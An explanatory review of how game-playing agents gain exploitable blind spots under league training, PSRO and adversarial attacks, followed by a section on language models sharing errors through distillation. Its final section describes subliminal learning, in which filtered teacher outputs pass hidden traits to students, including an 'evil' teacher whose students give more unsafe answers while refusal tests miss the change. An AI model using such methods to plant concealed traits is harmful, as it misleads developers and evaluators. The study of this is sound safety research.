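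In week-long trials with the same computing power, these exploiters built a much wider range of units than the exploiters in the copy of AlphaStar's league. The main agents became clearly stronger as a group, while the league as a whole improved only slightly. Because the new exploiters differed from the copy's in both their starting points and their restarts, the trials do not show how much of the benefit came from human strategies.

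After 57 days of training with these and other changes, the main agents won 35 of 36 games against players from the top two ranks, Master and Grandmaster. They also adapted to their opponents, for example by building many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which can detect hidden units, against burrowing Lurkers. But Han and colleagues had written rules into the training that encouraged exactly these responses, so the responses are weak evidence that varied opponents taught the agents to adapt.

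AlphaStar may have been narrow in Zerg against Zerg. Han and colleagues examined its public games and found that in this match-up it built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens, apart from workers and other support units. However, their own agent also preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers in self-play, so these may simply be good units in games between two strong Zerg players.

### When exploiters stop winning

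AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters may instead have had too little time to find the remaining weaknesses.

The Go attacks make the second explanation plausible. The adversary that learned the cyclic attack took 14% as much computation to train as KataGo. Fourteen percent of AlphaStar's 44 days of training would be about six days, but a main exploiter restarted after about one day. The comparison is rough because AlphaStar's exploiters began with human skills and the Go adversary began with none.

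Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw the same decline in their copy of AlphaStar's league. Their alternative, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters an opening from a collection of 193 human strategies. Some exploiters start from the current main agent and refine an opening that it already wins with often. Others start from the imitation agent and learn an opening that the main agent rarely carries out correctly.

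Agents told to follow an opening did not always do so. AlphaStar's reward measures how closely an agent's buildings and units match the chosen opening, and exploiters could get much of it by building the common items and skipping the important ones. ROA-Star instead rewards each correct item until the first mistake, then trains the agent directly towards the item it missed. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six unusual openings. After the same amount of training, agents with AlphaStar's reward never completed the final step correctly, while ROA-Star's agents did so 50–80% of the time.

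ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building, and they earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction. Adding only the prediction and scouting reward to the copy of AlphaStar raised its win rate against one Stalker strategy from 22% to 52%. So part of the weakness came from poor scouting, and the agent could improve without a new type of exploiter.

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with equal computing power, then played the main agents against all the models from both leagues.

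| Measure | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance against the other league | 22% | 78% |

The average of 70.2% includes a model that beat the agent 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues do not report how that model did against other opponents, so it may have exploited a blind spot or simply been a much better player.

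### How AlphaStar and ROA-Star did against people

AlphaStar's best-known result comes from anonymous games on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, where its final version was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Its opponents did not know who they were facing and could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

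After 50 games in an earlier round of testing, some players had noticed AlphaStar's three accounts, according to Scientific American. To keep AlphaStar anonymous, Vinyals and colleagues stopped that round early and spread the final games over several accounts. This made the rating fairer, but it also prevented people from learning how to beat the program.

Once people got to know AlphaStar, they found weaknesses. In December 2018 an early version beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 (DeepMind, 2019). MaNa then beat a newer version in a live game. Korzekwa (2019) writes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that MaNa repeatedly harassed the program's base and exploited its failure to manage its units sensibly.

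This loss has other possible explanations. The newer version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for only half as long as the one that won 5–0. Korzekwa thinks these were probably the main reasons, but doesn't rule out that the earlier version had the same weakness and MaNa needed a few games to find it.

Korzekwa also describes recordings of online games from mid-2019 in which players believed they had faced AlphaStar. In these games, their opponent walled itself into its own base, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that weren't working. Despite these mistakes, the suspected AlphaStar accounts seem to have won most of their games against Grandmasters.

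Huang and colleagues found public games in which Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with a Cannon Rush, an early attack in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base. They think poor scouting was the reason. DeepMind had tested AlphaStar against 17 strategies that it kept out of the league, including the Cannon Rush. But the test opponents were agents that had learned these strategies in a similar league, and people may have played the Cannon Rush differently. AlphaStar's improving results against the 17 strategies therefore didn't guarantee that it could handle the same strategies from people.

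Huang and colleagues tested repeated play by inviting three professionals to play 20 games each against ROA-Star, in two sessions a week apart. The players could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to try different ways of finding a weakness.

| Professional | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

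ROA-Star started well against all three professionals, but its win rate fell as they learned. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it consistently, because its overall win rate was at least 50% against each player. But that figure includes the first five games against each player, most of which ROA-Star won. It therefore won at most 7 of the last 15 against each of Jieshi and MacSed. The professionals may have been winning more often than ROA-Star by the end, although 15 games are too few to be sure. Even so, this was a much harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games, and ROA-Star did not lose consistently, as KataGo did against the cyclic attack.

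### An adversary that may just be a better player

None of these tests trained a new attacker against a frozen copy of the final agent, the method Wang and colleagues used on KataGo. Guo, Wu and colleagues used this method in StarCraft II in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), but against agents they had trained themselves. The victim agent played Zerg on a small map, chose from 165 ready-made actions and beat the game's built-in bots more than 94% of the time.

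The new adversary won 98% of its games against the victim, while one trained with the robot researchers' method won 31%. In this version of the game, agents earned rewards for collecting resources and killing enemies as well as for winning. The robot researchers' method maximises the adversary's own reward, which can rise without much harm to the victim. Guo and colleagues therefore trained their adversary to increase the difference between its reward and the victim's. When they rewarded only the final result, adversaries trained with either method won about 98% of their games, so the earlier 31% was not evidence that the victim was robust.

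But a 98% win rate doesn't show that the victim had a blind spot. In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the robot adversary from the runner made the runner almost unbeatable. By contrast, when Guo and colleagues hid the StarCraft adversary from its victim, the adversary still won 76% of games. They suggest it may have won by playing better rather than by confusing its victim.

The retraining results support this. After the victim practised against the adversary, it won or drew 89% of their games, up from 2%. Its win rate against a second, ordinary agent also rose, from 46% to 83%. Learning to block one peculiar trick would not normally improve play against other opponents this much, so the victim probably had a lot to learn in general before retraining.

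The adversary also won or drew 92% of its games against the second agent without any adaptation. Guo and colleagues had trained both agents by the same method, so the method may have given them the same weakness. It could equally be that the adversary was a stronger player than either agent. The Go researchers tested whether their adversary lost to amateurs whom the victim could beat, but Guo and colleagues did not run a similar test.

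### League training in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated ROA-Star's test against professionals with a newer StarCraft II agent. *Two-Bridge* (2026) provides an open and much smaller StarCraft II benchmark, which could reduce the compute needed to study how agents learn strategy.

More recently, researchers have also tried to get variety without human games. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains an agent from scratch to follow commands, such as building more workers. Early training games use randomly generated commands, so the agent has to practise the whole range of commands before it can settle on a favourite. It then plays scripted bots and past versions of itself, using AlphaStar's method of favouring difficult opponents. This may prevent the vicious cycle for strategies that the commands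 can express, but it does not directly help the agent find others.

Experiments in other games suggest that leagues reduce exploitability but can leave a lot of it. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies agents that share a resource, where a selfish agent may try to take more than its share. On a scale where 6 means the others have no protection, agents trained against a growing pool of exploiters scored 1.20–1.51, compared with 1.90–2.24 for agents trained against one fixed opponent. But the exploiter in this test backed down when others resisted. A selfish agent that never backed down sometimes took more, so the published scores somewhat understate how exploitable the league was.

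*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which a newly trained exploiter beat league-trained agents about 94% of the time. Most methods that trained both players still did better than training against a fixed opponent. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by playing defensively and using well-timed low kicks.

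## Does a more diverse set of opponents make agents harder to exploit?

AlphaStar's league became stronger when DeepMind added exploiters and human strategies, but nobody can calculate exploitability in a game as large as StarCraft II. In smaller games, researchers can calculate it, or repeatedly train new attackers and measure how long they take to succeed. Experiments in these games suggest that more diverse opponents can help, but a pool can become more diverse by some definitions without becoming harder to exploit.

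### Three meanings of diversity

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity, and it distinguishes two kinds. Agents differ in behaviour if they act differently in the same situation, and in results if they score differently against the same opponents. Diversity can also mean coverage, which is whether a pool contains the strategies it needs to avoid being exploited.

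Differences in behaviour may not matter. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who take different routes through a kitchen but both only carry onions. Differences in results are more informative, but they depend on which opponents the agents face. Two agents can score the same against everyone in the pool and very differently against an opponent outside it.

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures a pool's coverage by its population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the pool's policies. In games too large for that calculation, a developer has to judge coverage by behaviour or results instead.

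### A new strategy that changes nothing

Yao and colleagues use a variation on rock-paper-scissors, simplified slightly here, to show how misleading results can be. The agent has three extra moves, rock+, paper+ and scissors+, which its opponent lacks. Each works like the ordinary version but also beats that version, so rock+ beats rock. The agent's pool contains scissors, rock+ and paper+, and its training opponents have played only rock and paper. The table shows the agent's score with each strategy.

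| Agent's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (never met in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors (in the pool) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock+ (in the pool) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper+ (in the pool) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rock (candidate) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors+ (candidate) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's optimal strategy is to choose among the three extra moves with equal probability, which earns 1/3 of a point per round. The best mixture in its current pool is 40% scissors, 40% rock+ and 20% paper+, which earns 0.2 whatever the opponent does. The pool's exploitability is therefore 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13.

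A developer who wanted more varied results would add rock, because it draws against itself and loses to paper, and no mixture of the pool's strategies produces that pair of scores. But rock never does better than rock+, so adding it can't improve any mixture, and the exploitability stays at 0.13.

Adding scissors+ gives the agent all three extra moves and reduces its exploitability to zero. But scissors+ scores the same as scissors against both training opponents, so it looks redundant unless the developer also tests it against an opponent who plays scissors.

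### How policy-space response oracles build a pool

Many methods for increasing diversity build on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Start with a pool of one policy for each player, such as one that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record their average scores in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player only chooses which policy to use, and solve it for a mixture, usually a Nash equilibrium.
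4. Freeze the pool and use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool, fill in its scores, and go back to step 3.

Suppose the pool in the A, B, C example has collapsed to B. The best response is C, which wins 90% of games against B, so the next mixture is C alone. The best response to C is A. Once A is added, the pool contains all three strategies, and no strategy beats an equal mixture of them. The table gives exploitability as the best response's win rate above 50%, in percentage points.

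| Pool | Mixture that PSRO chooses | Exploitability of that mixture | Exploitability of the best mixture in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 40 | 40 |
| B, C | C | 40 | 13 |
| A, B, C | Equal | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, adding C has improved the pool but not the mixture that PSRO chooses. Playing B a third of the time and C the rest would hold any opponent to a 63% win rate, but PSRO does not play B because it has not yet discovered A. Yao and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the best mixture never rises from one round to the next and eventually reaches zero in any finite game. The mixture that PSRO chooses can still become more exploitable along the way.

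Unlike self-play, PSRO keeps its old policies, so B stays in the pool when C takes over. An equilibrium can still give some of these policies zero probability, which means new agents would get no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum share of the training games.

The proof assumes that step 4 finds an exact best response, which is the hard part in a large game. Each round resembles the attack on KataGo, which took a lot of computation, and PSRO may need many such rounds. In the worst case, as Lanctot and colleagues note, PSRO has to add every strategy in the game.

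### Rewarding agents for being different

Several researchers have tried to speed this up by also rewarding new agents for being different. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding agents that merely lose in new ways, so their measure, effective diversity, counts only agents in the pool's equilibrium mixture. It is the average score of one agent against another when both are drawn at random from that mixture, with losses counted as zero. It is 1/3 for a pool of rock, paper and scissors, and zero for a pool with one agent that beats all the others.

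To increase effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent only against opponents it beats or ties. They reason that training rock against paper would make rock more like scissors, which the pool already has. They found that the resulting pools beat those from ordinary PSRO in Colonel Blotto and a similar game, but they did not measure exploitability.

Training each agent only against opponents it beats or ties with can leave a pool badly exposed. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that earns 0.4 against each of the others. If the pool already contains rock, paper and scissors, the rock agent trains only against rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 on average against those two and the fourth move earns only 0.4, so the agent keeps playing rock.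 The same is true of the other two agents, so the pool never gains the fourth move. Ordinary PSRO would add it immediately, because it earns 0.4 against an equal mixture of the pool, while the other moves average 0.

Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's developers found it more important to overcome agents' weaknesses than to build on their strengths. When Yao and colleagues tested Balduzzi and colleagues' method on the card game Goofspiel, it won only 39% of games against ordinary PSRO.

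Perez Nieves and colleagues instead measure diversity by roughly how many distinct patterns of results the payoff table contains, so a near-copy of an existing agent adds little. They tested this on dozens of games and report that exploitability was never higher than PSRO's and was lower in most games. But their measure still depends on results within the pool, so it could not distinguish scissors+ from scissors in the example above.

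Yao and colleagues compare the policies themselves. At each round, they look for the policy π that maximises

u(π, σ) + λ × min dist(π, ρ)

where σ is the opponent's current mixture, u(π, σ) is the new policy's average score against it, and ρ can be any mixture of policies already in the pool. The distance, dist, measures how differently two policies choose their actions, and taking the minimum compares the new policy with the most similar mixture. The number λ sets how much difference counts relative to winning. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary PSRO.

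This method reached lower exploitability than the other methods tested in Leduc poker and in a game based on the results of 888 StarCraft II agents. In a version of Goofspiel too large to calculate exploitability exactly, it won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO and 64% against Balduzzi and colleagues' method. Yao and colleagues could not run Perez Nieves and colleagues' method on Leduc poker, because that method did not scale to games that require reinforcement learning. The results are therefore better evidence that rewarding difference can improve on PSRO than that this method uses the best measure of difference.

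Yao and colleagues overstate the benefit of their kind of diversity when they say that increasing it guarantees a closer approximation to equilibrium. In the example above, rock would earn the bonus because it is not a mixture of strategies in the pool, but adding it leaves the exploitability at 0.13. They do prove that enlarging the set of available mixtures can't make the pool more exploitable. The best value of λ varies from game to game, and they offer no rule for choosing it.

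### Testing a population with new attackers

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against a population of opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. They trained one main agent against several opponents that differed only in their random starting points. They then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it, as in the robot and Go experiments. One of their games was Laser Tag, which Lanctot and colleagues had also used, but Czempin and Gleave changed it so that an agent loses a point when it is tagged.

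The agents trained by ordinary self-play had trained for 25 million time steps, but an attacker needed fewer than 15 million on average to outscore one. The results varied widely, and some self-play agents resisted attack.

Agents trained against larger populations of opponents generally took longer to exploit. An attacker needed nearly twice as many steps to exploit an agent trained with 80 opponents as to exploit a self-play agent. But all 80 opponents trained for as long as the main agent, so the defence took 81 times as many training steps in total. Czempin and Gleave argue that this may be worthwhile when a developer can limit how often an attacker plays the agent.

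Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, but their average score against self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play agents was unstable. A real attacker could save its best version, so the time to the first successful attack is probably a better measure of robustness than the final average score.

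Their second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. A defender tries to stay near the target while an aggressor tries to get close to it and keep the defender away. Only the defender knows which landmark is the target, so the aggressor has to watch how the defender moves.

The attack did not work in Simple Push until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other any of 50 symbols that had no effect on the game. An attacker playing the defender then scored almost twice as much as a normal defender. Training the aggressor against just two opponents largely solved the problem. A new attacker with as much training as the aggressor did no better than a normal opponent, and training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents brought no clear further benefit.

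Czempin and Gleave suggest that two opponents are enough because Simple Push has only a few broad strategies. Alternatively, two separately trained opponents may send different symbols, so the aggressor learns to ignore the symbols. In either case, the number of opponents an agent needs depends on the game.

The study varied the number of opponents but did not measure how different they were. More opponents may help partly because each one is another chance to expose a weakness during training, as perhaps happened in Kujur's poker experiment. Czempin and Gleave themselves ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if they were trained to be as different as possible.

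### What one randomised agent can do

Training a population is not always the best use of computing power. Rudolph and colleagues included the original version of PSRO in their 7,000 runs, which favoured fairly simple policy gradient methods. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then reran the best five from new random starts. PSRO did poorly in most of the games. In one version of Hex, it found an exact equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings. In Liar's Dice, the policy gradient methods won about three-quarters of their games against it.

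One likely reason is that PSRO divides its training among many policies. Each run lasted 10 million steps, so a run that built a pool of 20 policies could train each one for only 500,000 steps. Rudolph and colleagues note that PSRO might have done better with more training.

They did not test any version of PSRO that rewards diversity. Yao and colleagues compared their version only with other forms of PSRO, not with well-tuned policy gradient methods. So neither study shows whether rewarding diversity would close the gap.

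The policy gradient methods had only one current policy for each player, but rewarding randomness can give opponents some of the variety they would face in a population. An agent that plays A, B and C equally often gives its opponent practice against all three, as a pool of three specialists would.

Randomness also prevents a promising strategy from disappearing before the agents can learn that it works. In the earlier calculation, agents tried C only once in 10,000 games, so training gave it a push of just 0.000036. Suppose a bonus for randomness keeps A and C at 5% each and leaves B at 90%. C then wins 84% of games against the pool and gets a push of 0.05 × (0.84 − 0.50) = 0.017, more than 400 times as large.

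A single policy that randomises can do better than a population when a game requires many unpredictable choices. For example, a player might secretly choose heads or tails in each of ten rounds while an opponent tries to guess. One policy can flip a coin every round. A pool of policies that never randomise would need at least 1,024 members to be equally unpredictable, because each choice the opponent sees rules out half of the remaining policies. With a smaller pool, an opponent who knew the policies could work out during the game which one it was facing.

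Randomised self-play would probably still miss long strategies such as the cyclic attack in Go, which a dedicated attacker found. Randomised self-play and dedicated attackers are therefore likely to find different weaknesses.

Even a simple strategy can beat agents trained with competitive methods. In the Street Fighter experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, agents from several such methods lost to low kicks, which didn't require a long series of unusual moves. The agents' training opponents had presumably seldom used low kicks well, although the agents may also just have been fairly weak players.

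### More partners without more variety

Cooperative games make it easier to separate the number of training partners from their variety. Nobody is trying to exploit the agent, so the test is how well it works with partners it has never met. Teiletche and colleagues compared five ways of training a cook in their kitchen game, then paired each cook with four new partners that followed fixed scripts. The table shows average rewards over five runs.

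| Training partners | Number | Average reward with new partners | Reward with the worst new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate self-play runs | 4 | 63 | 0 |
| The same kind of runs, plus earlier versions | 12 | 41 | 0 |
| Trained with a bonus for varied actions | 4 | 34 | 2 |
| Trained to work badly with one another | 4 | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 4 | 121 | 31 |

Tripling the number of partners by adding earlier versions of the same agents did not help. Those versions were less skilled but had much the same habits, and the self-play agents mostly handled onions. The results varied a lot between runs, so the difference between 63 and 41 doesn't show that the extra partners did harm.

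PopGen, Teiletche and colleagues' own method, uses a language model to write descriptions of different ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot. It then writes a program for each description and revises the program until it behaves as described. This creates variety directly, without relying on separate training runs to produce different habits.

Relying on separate runs to produce diverse opponents is inefficient, even if the runs have no tendency to develop the same habit. In the game with four landmarks, four runs that each picked one at random would cover all four only about 9% of the time, and covering them all would take just over eight runs on average. If only 1% of runs develop a particular habit, a developer would need 100 runs on average to get one example.

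Teiletche and colleagues also trained each cook with eight partners while varying how many were distinct, with copies making up the rest. With one or two distinct partners, every cook failed almost completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. This is good evidence that the variety of partners matters separately from their number, at least when an agent has to adapt to a partner's role.

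More variety did not make PopGen's cooks the best with every new partner. Two of the new partners only served soup and left the rest of the work to the cook. With these two, PopGen's cooks earned less than half as much as cooks whose training partners had learned to work badly with one another. The cooks that earned more spent most of their effort putting onions in the pot, which happened to be what these two partners needed.

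## Do language models that learn from each other's outputs share blind spots?

Game-playing agents get their blind spots from practice, or from the method they practise with. A language model can also acquire one by training on another model's outputs, even if the two never interact. For this to produce shared exploitable weaknesses, the training must make the model repeat the other model's mistakes, and an attacker must be able to exploit some of them. Researchers have studied shared mistakes much more than shared exploitable weaknesses.

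### How one model's outputs reach another's training

Language models learn from each other most directly through distillation, in which a new model (the student) can learn from text that an existing model (the teacher) wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, which contain more information. Models also write practice problems and example answers, known as synthetic data. They help choose which documents go into a training set and grade answers so that training can reinforce the better ones.

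*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) says that, as of November 2026, models increasingly write the data, design the filters and judge the results, all of which people used to do. The paper gives no figure for how much training data comes from models.

Developers may also train on model-written text unintentionally. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that such text spreads online, where it is hard to distinguish from human writing, and ends up in later training sets. Two companies that have never used each other's models may therefore both train on text from the same third model.

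### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. Two good models agree largely because both are right, so the comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
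|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Related models agreed more often. On Hugging Face, being from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models.

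However, models from different companies can also be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. A common origin seems likely, although a mix-up in the leaderboard's data could also explain the matching answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

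similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option, which adds 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final answer.

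Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. They compared only models from different developers, to keep distillation and continued training from affecting the result. But this doesn't rule out one developer distilling a competitor's model, or two developers using text from the same third model.

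Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If a developer used such a grader in training, the grader would probably reward the mistakes it shares with the model being trained.

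More recent models still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions from several benchmarks. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicts that all 15 would fail together on fewer than one of the questions, but they did so on 16. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model per company. Comparing models' errors two at a time can therefore greatly underestimate how often all of them fail on the same question.

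For comparison, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of a single model, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The formula is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of models and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.46, fifteen models would be worth about two independent ones. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

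### Why unrelated models can make the same mistakes

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that excess agreement depends on what a researcher counts as independent, and on which models and questions the comparison includes. For example, differences in question difficulty can raise measured similarity. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each answer all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Both score 80%, as in the earlier example. Even if their mistakes on hard questions are unrelated, Goel and colleagues' formula gives a similarity of 0.15, because it treats mistakes as equally likely on every question. Goel and colleagues checked for this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why similarity rises with accuracy.

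Some questions also have an especially tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Faulty answer keys can make models appear to share errors when they actually share knowledge. Helm's questions come from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions to an earlier manual review, which had flagged 374 of them (6.25%) as faulty.

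Even a small share of errors in the answer key can greatly increase how often models appear to make the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions, and two models each give the true answer 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three options at random. When the key marks both models wrong, they will have given the same answer 78% of the time, usually because both are right. If each model gives the true answer only 60% of the time, they will have given the same answer in 37% of such cases. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models agree more on their errors, as well as some of the 16 questions that all 15 leading models missed.

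Training on the same web text is another possible cause of shared blind spots. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. Some of this overlap is chance, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Four unrelated models that were each right 70% of the time would all miss about 24 of the questions. It is plausible that the models absorbed the same imbalance from the web, but the study does not test this.

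Models may also become similar because developers train them by similar methods. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined how models from ten families rate job applicants. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, increased agreement between models. Some of this was better agreement about applicant quality, but the number of applicants rejected by every model also rose. This is evidence that similar training methods make models more alike, although post-training often includes text or feedback from other models, so learning from each other may also have contributed.

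The main studies rule out different explanations:

| Study | Controls | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy and company, and architecture on Hugging Face | Hard questions, tempting wrong answers, faulty keys, shared data |
| Goel and colleagues | Accuracy and developer, with a check on difficulty | Tempting wrong answers, faulty keys, shared data, distillation between companies |
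| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | One model per company | Hard questions, faulty keys, shared data |
| *Monocultural Biases* | Models before and after post-training | Which part of post-training is responsible |

These studies show that different models share errors. None of them compares otherwise identical models with and without training on one another's outputs, so they don't show that this training is the cause.

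### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also give similar answers when there is no single right one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity of a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

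These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas normally score. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they responded to the same prompt in a similar style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt and style don't explain all of the similarity. But neither study compared the models' answers with human answers.

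When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. People might also choose a river often, so the comparison with people matters. Time was also among the topics with the least varied answers, out of 12 tested, and changing the prompt produced more variety.

Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but do not test them. A shared tendency to write about rivers is also not a weakness. Similar outputs matter more when models serve as training partners, because replacing one simulated user with another may add less variety than a developer expects. The replacement can still add some variety. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on simulator collapse, tricks that worked on one simulated user worked poorly on others.

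### What a student inherits from its teacher

Researchers can test whether distillation causes shared errors by training the same student model with and without a teacher. The cleanest example comes from particle physics, where *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small networks to classify the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added, so students can become more accurate even as they share more of their teachers' errors.

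Language models can even inherit traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

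Nief and colleagues argue that this inheritance is a fragile side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. In their experiments, inheritance was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also weakened when the conversation didn't open with the same instructions as in training. One student named wolves in about 50% of answers with those instructions and 13% without them. The original model's rate was 9%.

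When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, they instead found that inheritance was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student at the lowest rank named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose training changed all the weights. With far more data, training all the weights also passed on the preference, so the effect is not limited to LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce.

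Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. One proposed explanation, described by Feng and colleagues, is that networks contain accidental links between words and numbers. If making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, the teacher will produce those numbers more often. Learning those numbers then makes a student more likely to say "owl", but only if it has the same links. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the internal changes representing a trait carried over between two versions of one model, but not between model families.

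Feng and colleagues found weak inheritance across different starting models. In a related experiment, a teacher answered ordinary questions instead of continuing number sequences, and its preferences still passed to unrelated students after filtering. Later work found subtle traces of those preferences in its answers. Students can learn from such traces in the usual way, without relying on the teacher's accidental links.

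A student can also inherit harmful tendencies. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil and trained students on its answers to unrelated tasks. As the training data grew, the students' share of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. They still refused plainly harmful requests about as often, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the problem.

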